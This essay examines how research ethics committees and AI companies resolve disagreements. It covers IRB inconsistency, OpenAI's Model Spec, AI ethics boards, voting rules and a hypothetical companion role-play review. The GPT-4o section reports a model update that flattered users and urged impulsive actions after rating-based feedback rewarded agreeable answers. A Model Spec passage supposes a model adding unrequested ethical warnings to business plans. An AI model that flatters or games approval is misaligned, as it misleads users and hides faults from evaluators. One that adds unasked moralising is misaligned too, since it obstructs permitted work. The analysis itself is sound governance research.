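In *Research Ethics Committees* (2004), Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin defend some inconsistency between committees. They accept that differences due to carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest are bad, but give three arguments against trying to remove the rest: different judgments need not be unjust to the patients concerned, committees have no access to a single moral truth that all their decisions should match, and the review process has moral importance apart from its outcome.

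The argument about justice is strongest when both decisions leave people adequately protected. If one committee allows WHEAT and another doesn't, babies in both places still get one of two accepted feeding practices. The argument is much weaker if one board approves a study that exposes children to a serious danger the other board noticed. The argument about moral truth is also limited, because even if several answers are reasonable, others are plainly wrong, such as counting a $50 payment as a medical benefit.

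Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma". A board that follows fixed rules makes consistent decisions but excludes many morally relevant details, while a board that uses discretion can consider those details but makes inconsistent decisions. They compare boards with judges who sentence criminals, and favor discretion.

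If the HRA had banned opt-out consent in all trials, all 12 committees would have refused WHEAT, even though parents had helped to design it. If it had allowed opt-outs whenever a trial compares two standard treatments, all 12 would have approved it, even though three thought parents were entitled to be asked. Both rules would have made the committees consistent, so consistency is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

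Trace and Kolstoe argue that committees can't avoid hard moral questions because new research keeps raising them. Some people would leave those questions alone and ask only that committees apply written codes consistently, which Trace and Kolstoe agree is an easier goal. Two boards may reasonably disagree about whether a small risk to healthy volunteers is worth taking, provided that each can explain its answer, but they should not disagree about whether a law applies to a blood sample.

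Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* describes variation as a chance for "reasonable and caring people to disagree" and work towards a public consensus. This requires each board to learn what the others decided and why. Britain's system mostly prevents that because only one committee reviews each study. Without the WHEAT test, the nine committees that approved the trial would never have had to answer the three that did not.

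### Choosing a lenient board

Inconsistency between boards gives researchers a reason to look for a favorable one. HRA guidance allows British researchers to apply to another committee after a refusal, and Gale and colleagues advise those who consider the refusal unjustified to do so with a detailed defense.

Like an appeal, review by a second committee can correct a mistaken refusal, but a researcher who keeps resubmitting can also get a bad trial approved. If committees decide independently, a study that 80 percent of them would refuse has a 67 percent chance of being approved within five attempts.

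A regulator could limit the number of attempts and require applicants to submit every earlier refusal with the new application. The next committee would then have to explain why it disagreed. But it might defer too readily to the first committee, which would make a second attempt less useful to a researcher with a good case. This drawback seems acceptable, since the alternative is to let the most lenient committee in the country decide for all of them.

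Researchers can also be selective about the first board they submit to. In American studies reviewed by a single board, the research team is responsible for identifying that board. Most teams probably care more about speed and cost than about leniency, but a team with a doubtful protocol has an incentive to look for a lenient board.

### One board for a whole study

The US government has dealt with inconsistency mainly by reducing the number of boards that review each study. Since January 2018 the National Institutes of Health has required a single IRB for most of the multi-site research it funds, and the Common Rule later added a similar requirement. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 workshop on how single IRB review was going. The 63 invited participants came from 47 institutions,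 funders, regulators and independent boards.

They said that many hospitals still reviewed the studies themselves. A hospital remains responsible for research on its premises, so it has good reasons to check its staff, its equipment and local laws. But some repeated the entire assessment that the single board was supposed to make. Researchers then had to fill in two applications, and the lead team had to relay messages between the board and every site. Green, Goodman and colleagues concluded that many of the expected benefits had not yet appeared, but still thought the aim was achievable.

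The single board may also know too little about each site. In a trial comparing two accepted treatments, the extra risk depends on which one a hospital normally uses. A board in Boston may not know which treatment doctors in rural Texas normally use, and might approve a study that conflicts with another state's law. The workshop participants wanted exceptions for such cases, and for simple low-risk studies that local boards can usually approve in under two weeks.

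Having a single board review a trial for every site prevents visible contradictions between boards, but it does not make the decision more likely to be right. Suppose a trial plans to recruit at 12 hospitals, and a quarter of boards would refuse it. If each hospital's board reviews the trial separately, about nine hospitals take part. If one board picked at random decides for all of them, there is a 75 percent chance that all 12 take part and a 25 percent chance that none do. The average is nine hospitals either way, but under single review the whole trial depends on one board's judgment.

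Patients also lose a safeguard when only one board reviews a study, because no other board can catch a problem it misses. A third board, for example, sought federal review of the smallpox vaccine trial that two others had accepted. This safeguard hardly matters for an observational study like the one at the 43 clinics, and the savings from using a single board could be large. But a second opinion may be worth several months of paperwork for a first trial of a risky drug in children.

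### Comparing boards without multiplying reviews

Some institutions compare their boards without sending every study to all of them. Ohio State University has several IRBs and a policy committee that discusses widespread inconsistencies among them, according to *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*. If one board approves a type of study without questions and another demands many changes, the committee can ask whether the first is allowing too much risk, then decide how all the boards should handle the issue. This works within a university, where the boards share an employer, but two unrelated hospitals have no comparable committee overseeing both their boards.

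Gale and colleagues want the HRA to keep testing consistency and to build a searchable collection of past decisions. The collection would need to include the reasons on both sides. The researchers also want guidance on opt-out consent, though they prefer case-by-case judgment informed by patients to rigid top-down rules.

Nobody has shown that any of these measures leads to better decisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 studies of research ethics review and found no controlled trial of a review procedure. None of the studies that discussed the quality of boards' decisions defined it in a way that others could measure. Researchers tended to measure what was easier to count, such as how long a review took or who sat on the board. Only seven of the studies were about research participants.

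Without such a measure, an administrator can make boards more alike without knowing whether they have improved. A practical first step would be to send a small random sample of studies to a second board that doesn't know the first board's decision. A regulator that oversees 2,000 studies a year might do this with 40. Each study would proceed under the first board's decision unless the second board found a serious danger.

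Staff could then correct any factual errors and misreadings of the rules. If the two boards agree on the facts and the rules but still reach opposite decisions, the regulator could publish both boards' reasons and ask people like those who would take part in the study which reasons they find more convincing.

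## How AI developers now decide contested behavior

AI developers also have to reach a single decision when their staff disagree about values. They have no regulation like the Common Rule that specifies who must take part or how many must agree, so they write their own procedures and publish only some of them. Outsiders learn about particular disputes mostly from company statements, news reports and lawsuits, which sometimes conflict.

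### How OpenAI writes rules for its models

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, first released in 2024. Some of the rules are fixed, such as the one against helping a user make a bomb. Others are defaults that a user can change. For example, a model should not normally be abusive, but it should generally agree if a user asks it to make fun of them.

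In one of its published examples, OpenAI settles a dispute about values in advance. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it stresses that the user must first justify the business ethically. An employee who thinks nobody should help sell cigarettes would object, and no test of the model could prove them wrong.

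According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments have given their views. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates.

OpenAI does not say in this account how it resolves disagreements among those people, including how many of them must approve a change, whether the safety or legal staff can block one alone, or who breaks a deadlock. Members of a US board know before a meeting how many votes a motion needs to pass. OpenAI's employees may know of an equivalent rule, but the public does not know of one.

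OpenAI says that "real consensus is often possible", especially when staff write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is plausible, since wording a condition exactly can do the same for an IRB. But OpenAI gives no figures to support its impression, and it may be counting some deference as consensus. A rule for disagreement would matter most where consensus was not possible.

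Staff can also end up reconsidering a settled rule, because the models do not always behave as the Model Spec describes. When staff find a mismatch, they may change either the model or the document. Suppose a model keeps adding ethical warnings to tobacco business plans. Staff could retrain it, or they could decide that the warnings are right and rewrite the example in the Model Spec. Either choice would be a value judgment, even if staff treated the mismatch as a software bug.

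The public has some influence on the rules. OpenAI asked participants to rank model responses in cases where the ideal behavior might be subjective, and each person reviewed five to 20 prompts. It then turned their rankings and reasons into proposed changes, focusing on where their views differed most from the existing rules. Participants' views can lead to a proposal, but OpenAI staff approve the final text. The British data access committee METADAC went further and made two former study participants members.

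OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings to deal with cases its drafters did not foresee. Courts issue those rulings and usually explain them. OpenAI does not identify anyone in its account who issues such rulings for the Model Spec.

The Model Spec also covers only the model's own behavior. OpenAI has separate policies for monitoring users and enforcing its terms, so employees who disagree about whether to report a user to the police cannot use the Model Spec to settle the matter.

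### Councils and trusts at other companies

Several companies have councils or boards that deal with ethical questions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) distinguishes between internal boards, made up of employees, and external boards, which are separate legal bodies. An internal board can get information more easily, but management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice. An external board is more independent but depends heavily on what the company chooses to tell it.

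The table shows how much the powers of these bodies vary. The descriptions of Google DeepMind and Microsoft date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Body | What it does | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews projects against the company's AI principles | Recommends whether a model should go ahead, and on what conditions |
| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | Advises leaders on the opportunities and problems that AI presents | Gives advice only |
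| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses company directors | Elects a majority of the board of directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts | Can override Meta's decision on a post |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a firm legal position because its power comes from a special class of shares, but its trustees have only indirect influence over everyday decisions about a model's behavior. If Anthropic's staff disagreed about how the company's model Claude should answer a question on tobacco, the trustees could affect the answer only through the directors they choose.

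Google DeepMind's council is closer to such decisions, but it makes recommendations that someone else has to accept or reject. Neither this right nor the trust's right to elect directors is a rule for settling disagreements among employees.

Companies can also run into trouble when they choose a board's members. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council of eight people, and employees petitioned to remove two controversial members. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it because of the disagreement over its membership, before it could give much advice.

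### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company had checked the update in four ways:

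1. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality and usefulness.
2. Experienced staff talked with the model to see whether its behavior seemed right.
3. Safety tests, which could block a release, looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
4. A small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

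OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

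The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI judged it by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of feedback it had also used to help train the update. OpenAI says these ratings can favor agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could do well in the trial because of the fault the trial should have caught. The testers' impressions were vaguer but were a more independent check.

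Members of the boards that Laura Stark observed tended to be most persuaded by opinions based on professional experience. At OpenAI, favorable numbers from a trial outweighed the professional experience of testers who could say only that something felt wrong.

OpenAI's testers could only advise. A university cannot approve a study that its IRB has refused, but OpenAI could release a model whatever its testers thought. The case does not show that a vote would have produced a better result, because OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, whether any asked for a delay, or who made the final decision. If three of 20 testers had been uneasy, a majority vote would also have released the update.

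The company was able to reverse its decision. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A user who had quit a job on the model's advice that weekend would have had a harder time reversing that decision.

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, could block future releases even if user trials looked good and the evidence was hard to measure. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not say how much doubt is enough to block a release or who decides. It could release the next update over the objections of three of 20 testers without breaking its promise.

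### The decision not to alert the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The company closed the account but did not alert the police. On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people, most of them at a school, and wounded at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police identified the user, who was found dead at the school, as the suspect.

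The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the account. The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, says some of them saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the same Journal report but says the employees themselves decided not to alert the authorities.

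The lesson of the case depends on which of these happened. If the group talked itself out of a referral, the fault may lie in how its members discussed the account or understood the rule. If managers overruled people who wanted to call the police, a better discussion among the dozen employees might not have changed the outcome.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had examined the account and not found "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. She did not describe the internal debate.

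People who were at the school during the shooting, including students and teachers, give a different account in 30 complaints they filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 2, 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the user a credible threat and recommended telling the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it firsthand.

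OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that neither Lehane nor public relations played any role in the decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. Who overruled whom is still in dispute.

British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In December a California judge ordered the release of the user's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). They should help people judge how clear the warning was, but they cannot show what OpenAI's staff said to one another.

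The employees may have disagreed about the facts, the rule or the values behind it. They had to predict whether the user would attack anyone, with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's reviewers may not have known that the user had allegedly also simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Whether violent scenes with no date or target could count as an "imminent" risk depended on what the rule meant.

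Even if employees had known the exact odds, they could have disagreed about which policy was right, because their values differ. Suppose 1,000 accounts look equally worrying, and five of those users will attack someone. If the company reports all 1,000, police may question 995 people who would never have hurt anyone. If it reports none, it gives no warning of five attacks. An employee who puts more weight on privacy may choose differently from one who puts more weight on preventing deaths.

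OpenAI has since changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. She said the company would report the account it closed in June 2025 under the new criteria. The messages in the account have not changed, so the different decision must come mainly from the new criteria, although anyone applying them now also knows what happened later.

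In her letter of February 26, 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the company may have loosened its rule before the attack. If it did, staff could have looked again at the accounts they had narrowly decided not to report. O'Leary did not say whether anyone did. She wrote that OpenAI discovered the suspect's second account only after the suspect's name became public.

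OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* repeats the new policy and describes the referral criteria as flexible. Flexibility helps when a dangerous user avoids naming a target, but it also makes inconsistent decisions more likely. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national reporting threshold. It would apply to every company in Canada, but people would still disagree about where to set it.

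Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the original decision, including the people of Tumbler Ridge, whom it might affect. Outsiders therefore could not challenge it as a researcher can challenge an IRB's refusal, and only the employees who wanted to call the police could have pressed the matter further. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

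### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. The board spent more than a year considering Project ION, a plan to mount a Taser on a drone. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited trial, in which police would have used the drone only when it might save an officer from having to fire a gun.

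The disagreement was partly about values. Members accepted that the drone might save lives, and Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. In Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, the members who later resigned explain that the majority did not trust some police agencies to follow the rules. Officers had already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint. The majority also worried that police would use the drones disproportionately against Black and other marginalized communities. A research review that the board commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, so it did not settle the disagreement.

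The board expected Axon might go ahead anyway, so it specified the controls that a responsible trial would need, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police get approval from legislators. This gave the company useful advice even if it rejected the board's main recommendation.

On June 2, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras that streamed live video. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and on June 6 nine of them resigned.

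Accounts of the board's size differ. The members who resigned say that nine of 12 left, while Schuett and colleagues say nine of 11, apparently taking the total from Axon's 2019 report. Twelve must be closer to the truth, because the board's 8–4 vote required at least 12 members.

Eight members voted against the trial, so if all 12 voted, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported it. The nine wrote in *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) that they had always known their role was advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Members who accepted losing a vote or being overruled by the company could still object to not being consulted.

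Axon then paused the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant to start a conversation about a possible solution, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations and the public criticism came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which had more effect. Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. The former ethics board members later said that it was still promoting armed ones, and The Markup reported that it had bought a maker of military drones.

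By its members' own account, the board had earlier persuaded Axon not to put facial recognition in its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. An advisory board can have considerable influence while the company wants to listen, but its members have few options when the company stops. They can resign in protest only once, and Axon replaced its board with a council that comments on a limited number of products.

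Resigning is also easier for outsiders than for employees. Under terms Axon published in 2019, members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, with two official meetings a year, so a member who left gave up about $15,000 a year. An employee who resigned over a decision like the one in June 2025 would lose a salary and might be unable to publicly explain why they left.

### Voting rules for an AI ethics board

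Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all AI ethics boards to decide by voting. They do not test which rules work best, but they set out the choices that a company would have to make:

- **Majority:** the board could require more than half of the votes, a larger share such as 67 percent, or only more votes than any other option. It could count against its total membership or only against the members present.
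- **Voting rights:** everyone could vote, or only the members of a subcommittee. The board could also give an outside expert a temporary vote on one issue.
- **Quorum:** the minimum attendance could be anything from one member to all of them.
- **Abstentions and proxies:** the board could allow or forbid members to abstain, or to have someone else vote for them.
- **Meetings:** the board could meet on a schedule, when something urgent comes up, or both.

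When a board has more than two options, the outcome can depend on whether an option needs a majority or just the most votes to win. Suppose four members of a ten-member board want to release a model as it is, three want to restrict it first and three want to delay it. If the option with the most votes wins, the company releases the model unchanged, although six of the ten members wanted more caution. If an option needs six votes to win, the board has to keep talking or hold another vote between two of the options.

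A higher voting threshold can make a board stricter or more lenient. On a ten-member board that needs a 67 percent majority, four members can stop a release if the vote is to approve it, or let it through if the vote is to block it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold or quorum could bias a board toward inaction. If an ethics board can only object, unlike an IRB, the company goes ahead when the board does not act.

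Schuett and colleagues also mention quadratic voting, which lets members show how strongly they feel. Usually, each member gets a fixed number of points, and the points needed to vote on an issue equal the square of the number of votes cast. A member with 16 points could cast one vote on each of 16 issues or four votes on a single issue. This would help a minority that cares strongly about one release, but a member can feel strongly and be wrong, and members might exaggerate their concern to win. Schuett and colleagues think most boards will keep to one vote per person.

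Schuett and colleagues list paper ballots, shows of hands, postal voting and electronic voting without recommending any of them. FDA committees agreed unanimously less often after the agency switched to simultaneous voting, which suggests that the voting method can matter. Schuett and colleagues expect the choice between in-person and remote meetings to matter less than most of the other choices.

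A company must also decide whether the board's decisions will be binding. A contract with an external board could make them binding, and could also let the company's directors override a decision by a majority as large as the board's. If the company broke the contract, it would usually have to pay compensation, but the board could not force it to comply. An internal board would find it very difficult to bind the company legally, so its members would have to rely on persuasion, publicity or the threat of resignation.

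### How Meta's Oversight Board votes

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of whose decisions bound a company. It had 22 members at the time. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to threaten the board's budget after an unwelcome ruling. Members serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

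The board decides by a majority of the members present, who vote in person or electronically. They may not send proxies and, unlike IRB members, may not abstain when deciding a case. This makes the result clearer, but it hides the doubts of a member who finds neither side convincing.

The board can partly make up for this by publishing minority views, which don't name the dissenters. It does not publish minutes of its meetings, although it has sometimes let reporters attend.

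The Oversight Board's usual cases are also easier to reverse than some decisions about AI models. If the board finds that Meta wrongly removed a post, Meta can restore it, though perhaps too late for the debate it belonged to. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a ruling after the Tumbler Ridge shooting could only have changed how the company handled later cases.

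## Applying committee procedures to a contested model behavior

An AI company could borrow most of an IRB's procedures, but a protocol covers a limited number of people for a limited time, while a rule about a model's behavior reaches all its users at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe how OpenAI changed a product with hundreds of millions of users and inadvertently destabilized some of them. If a behavior seriously harms one person in 10,000, a study with 200 participants will probably harm nobody, but a product with 300 million users will harm about 30,000.

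A company can often correct a rule within days, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. It can then decide provisionally and look at the results, as long as the harm in the meantime is small or reversible.

The people who decide on a contested model behavior are usually employees of the model's developer. No regulation comparable to the Common Rule makes their refusal binding, and managers can overrule them or disband their board.

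### Reviews modeled on IRBs

Most AI research falls outside the remit of IRBs, which review risks to human subjects and not to society. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute, HAI, do not receive the money until they have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

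1. The researchers write a short statement about the project's risks to society and how they will reduce them.
2. At least two faculty panelists, one from the project's field and one from a contrasting field, each rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
3. The panel meets to discuss the projects that caused the most concern.
4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
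5. The funder makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 smaller ones to respond, and it eventually supported all 41. Some researchers made commitments during the review. For example, a team building AI tutors agreed to design them assuming a teacher would be in the room.

In a survey, 58 percent of researchers said Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and the reported range was 37 to 77 percent. Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 researchers, of whom four named a concrete change they had made and six more expected an effect later.

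One medical researcher complained that the review did not help with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms. But Stanford HAI (2024), reporting on more than 160 proposals, explains that if no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the funder it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

Stanford University (2023) said several major tech companies were using its review as a template. These companies would need something to withhold, as Stanford withholds grant money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest withholding permission to hire. For a dispute over a model's behavior, withholding permission to release the model would be more direct.

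Facebook has reviewed its own research since 2014, after it drew heavy criticism for an experiment in which its scientists altered users' news feeds to test whether this affected their emotions. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* quotes Molly Jackman, a research manager at the company, who called the review process largely a response to feedback.

Jackman (2016) explains in *Research review at Facebook* that a trained research lead can quickly approve a routine study, such as a test of a button's color. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal subjects go to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. Work starts only when the full group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the drawbacks. Read literally, this rule lets any one of the five hold up a study.

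Facebook had announced earlier that the reviewers would come from its own research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams, and that outside experts could advise them. The process covered research, so a team that changed a product for everyone without studying the effects might never have had to go through it.

Critics doubt that reviewers inside a company can be independent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies described having little authority over products and depending on support from leaders. They made more progress when they presented a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. A reviewer who thinks it is wrong to profit from lonely people may therefore argue that a feature creates legal risk. If the lawyers find no such risk, the reviewer's moral objection remains unanswered.

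*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) argues that competition leads companies to suppress ethics work, and its examples include Google's conflict with the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It relies on public documents, so it offers little direct evidence of how people inside the companies made decisions.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving review bodies a binding veto, mainly over military uses of AI research. A veto would need a trigger defined in advance, a collective decision, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. People from the communities at risk would vote alongside the experts.

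In Sahoo and colleagues' mathematical model, responsibility is only about 13 percent enforceable in a chain of six decision-makers without a veto. The model assumes that responsibility is 100 percent enforceable with a veto, so it cannot show that an institution would obey one. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body.

A committee without a veto may be unable to stop a feature even when its members all agree. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, all eight members of OpenAI's council on well-being warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, but the company reportedly kept working on the feature.

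### Which procedures transfer

The judgments in the table are inferences from how research boards, hospital committees and data access committees work. None of the evidence on those committees comes from disputes inside an AI company.

| Procedure | Does it transfer? | What it needs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Yes | Some reviewers from outside the product team | Reviewers defer to people who control their pay or promotion |
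| Vote | Yes, if the company must act on the result | A fixed list of voters and a threshold set in advance | Managers add voters or ignore the result |
| Postponement | Partly | An end date and a rule for the meantime | A disputed behavior continues while reviewers wait |
| Delegation | Yes, for facts and wording | An exact standard for the delegate to check | The delegate settles a question of values alone |
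| Escalation | Yes, if the higher body has different incentives | A deadline and protection for those who escalate | The case goes to the executive who wants the release |
| Written criteria | Yes, especially for routine cases | Worked examples and someone to rule on new cases | The criteria go out of date, or the model does not follow them |

Of the committee procedures, postponement changes most in effect when applied to a model's behavior. An IRB's delay keeps a study from starting, but a behavior that a company has already released continues while the reviewers wait, as treatment does when a hospital committee is divided.

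Written criteria for a model's behavior raise a difficulty that data access committees do not have. A committee member reads the terms and applies them to perhaps a few dozen requests a year, while a model has to apply a behavior rule in millions of conversations with no reviewer present. Reviewers may agree on the phrase "signs of dependence" and then find that the model applies it to people who are not dependent.

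### Nine reviewers and one disputed behavior

In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant role-plays romance with adults who ask for it. Some show signs of dependence: they talk to it for hours a day, cancel plans with friends to do so and become distressed during outages. Nine reviewers must decide whether the assistant should continue the role play with these users or give them notice and phase it out over a month.

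The reviewers first separate the factual questions from the others. They need to know how accurately the company can recognize dependence, whether the role play makes it worse, and what happens to people when the role play stops.

The best evidence on the second question comes from randomized trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the main trial, the researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

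Participants who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than those who talked to the relationship-avoiding versions. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

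The trial involved ordinary adults discussing personal matters or politics, so it did not test romantic role play with people who were already dependent. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion service Character.AI, is closer to the case. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. But people whose friendships are already failing may also be more likely to keep using a companion.

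There is also evidence that stopping can hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 occasions when companies altered or withdrew AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose immediately. The reaction tended to be worse when the change disrupted the relationship more or when users had little help with the transition. The researchers may have overestimated the typical reaction, because they included changes short of a full loss of access only if users had visibly objected.

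How a company words a refusal may also matter. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes what happened when the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. Companions that had previously joined in now replied, "let's change the subject." Do and colleagues cite this work as evidence that users can mourn a companion that is still available.

The company could answer the question about accuracy with its own data. Suppose a million adults use the role play and 10,000 of them are dependent. A detector that catches 80 percent of those users and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag 8,000 dependent people and 19,800 others. About 71 percent of the people affected by the rule would not be dependent.

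These facts count against encouraging attachment and against cutting people off overnight. They do not settle how far a company may restrict adults for their own good, or whether it may profit from a habit it suspects is harmful. Separating the questions also has a drawback, because "dependence" is partly a value judgment. Few people would use the word for someone who spends three hours a day talking to a spouse.

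Before they discuss the case, the reviewers each write down a provisional vote, their main reason and what would change their mind. Six want to continue the role play and three want to end it. Only three of the nine say that better data could change their vote. Stanford's panelists also record their concerns before they meet. Writing first protects junior staff from following a senior colleague, but it can make people stubborn, and company lawyers may worry that the notes will be used in a lawsuit.

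During the discussion, one reviewer switches sides because of the results on attachment. The reviewers then vote simultaneously, five to four for continuing. Goizueta Business School reports that when FDA committees changed to simultaneous voting, their discussions also became less hierarchical. That would help in a company, where some reviewers may report to others, but a reviewer who votes without hearing the others' final reasons may miss a good one.

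The company's rules, written before this case arose, require six votes out of nine for either option. If neither gets six, a default applies until the review date: users keep what they already have, nobody new gets it, and the model must not encourage more of it. In this case, the assistant continues role play that flagged adults have already begun but starts none with anyone flagged later. It also no longer asks users to stay longer or acts hurt when they leave.

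The higher threshold makes the result depend less on who is on the panel. If 60 percent of all suitable reviewers would continue the role play, a simple majority of nine picked at random would still vote to end it 27 percent of the time. Requiring six votes cuts that to 10 percent, but in 42 percent of cases neither side gets six votes and the default applies.

The five reviewers in the majority can fairly object that they won the vote but did not get what they voted for. The people who wrote the default have more power than anyone on the panel. A product team could also exploit the default by releasing a feature early so that its users count as existing ones, which is a reason to use a stricter default for anything unreleased. Even the softer role play may not reduce attachment, because Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment.

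The reviewers schedule a new vote in 90 days and ask to know by then how many flagged users a clinician would consider dependent, how many cut down their use, and how many write about self-harm. If the date passes without a vote, the case goes automatically to the next level, so nobody can win by leaving it off the agenda. The disadvantage is that users' attachment can grow during those 90 days. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations increased over only four weeks.

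The minutes give the minority's reasons without names. Three of the four thought the company should not earn money from a habit it had reason to consider harmful. The fourth found the evidence of harm weak but thought a month's notice would make stopping fairly painless. The next panel can see that new data might change one of these votes but probably not the other three. A manager could still guess who wrote what, and a leaked copy would embarrass the company.

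Any three reviewers can escalate a decision, and three of the four who wanted to end the role play do so. The case goes to a committee of directors and outside members, which has 14 days to confirm the default, choose either option or send the case back with a specific question. The default stays in force in the meantime. A secretary passes on the request without the reviewers' names because they may work for people who want the feature.

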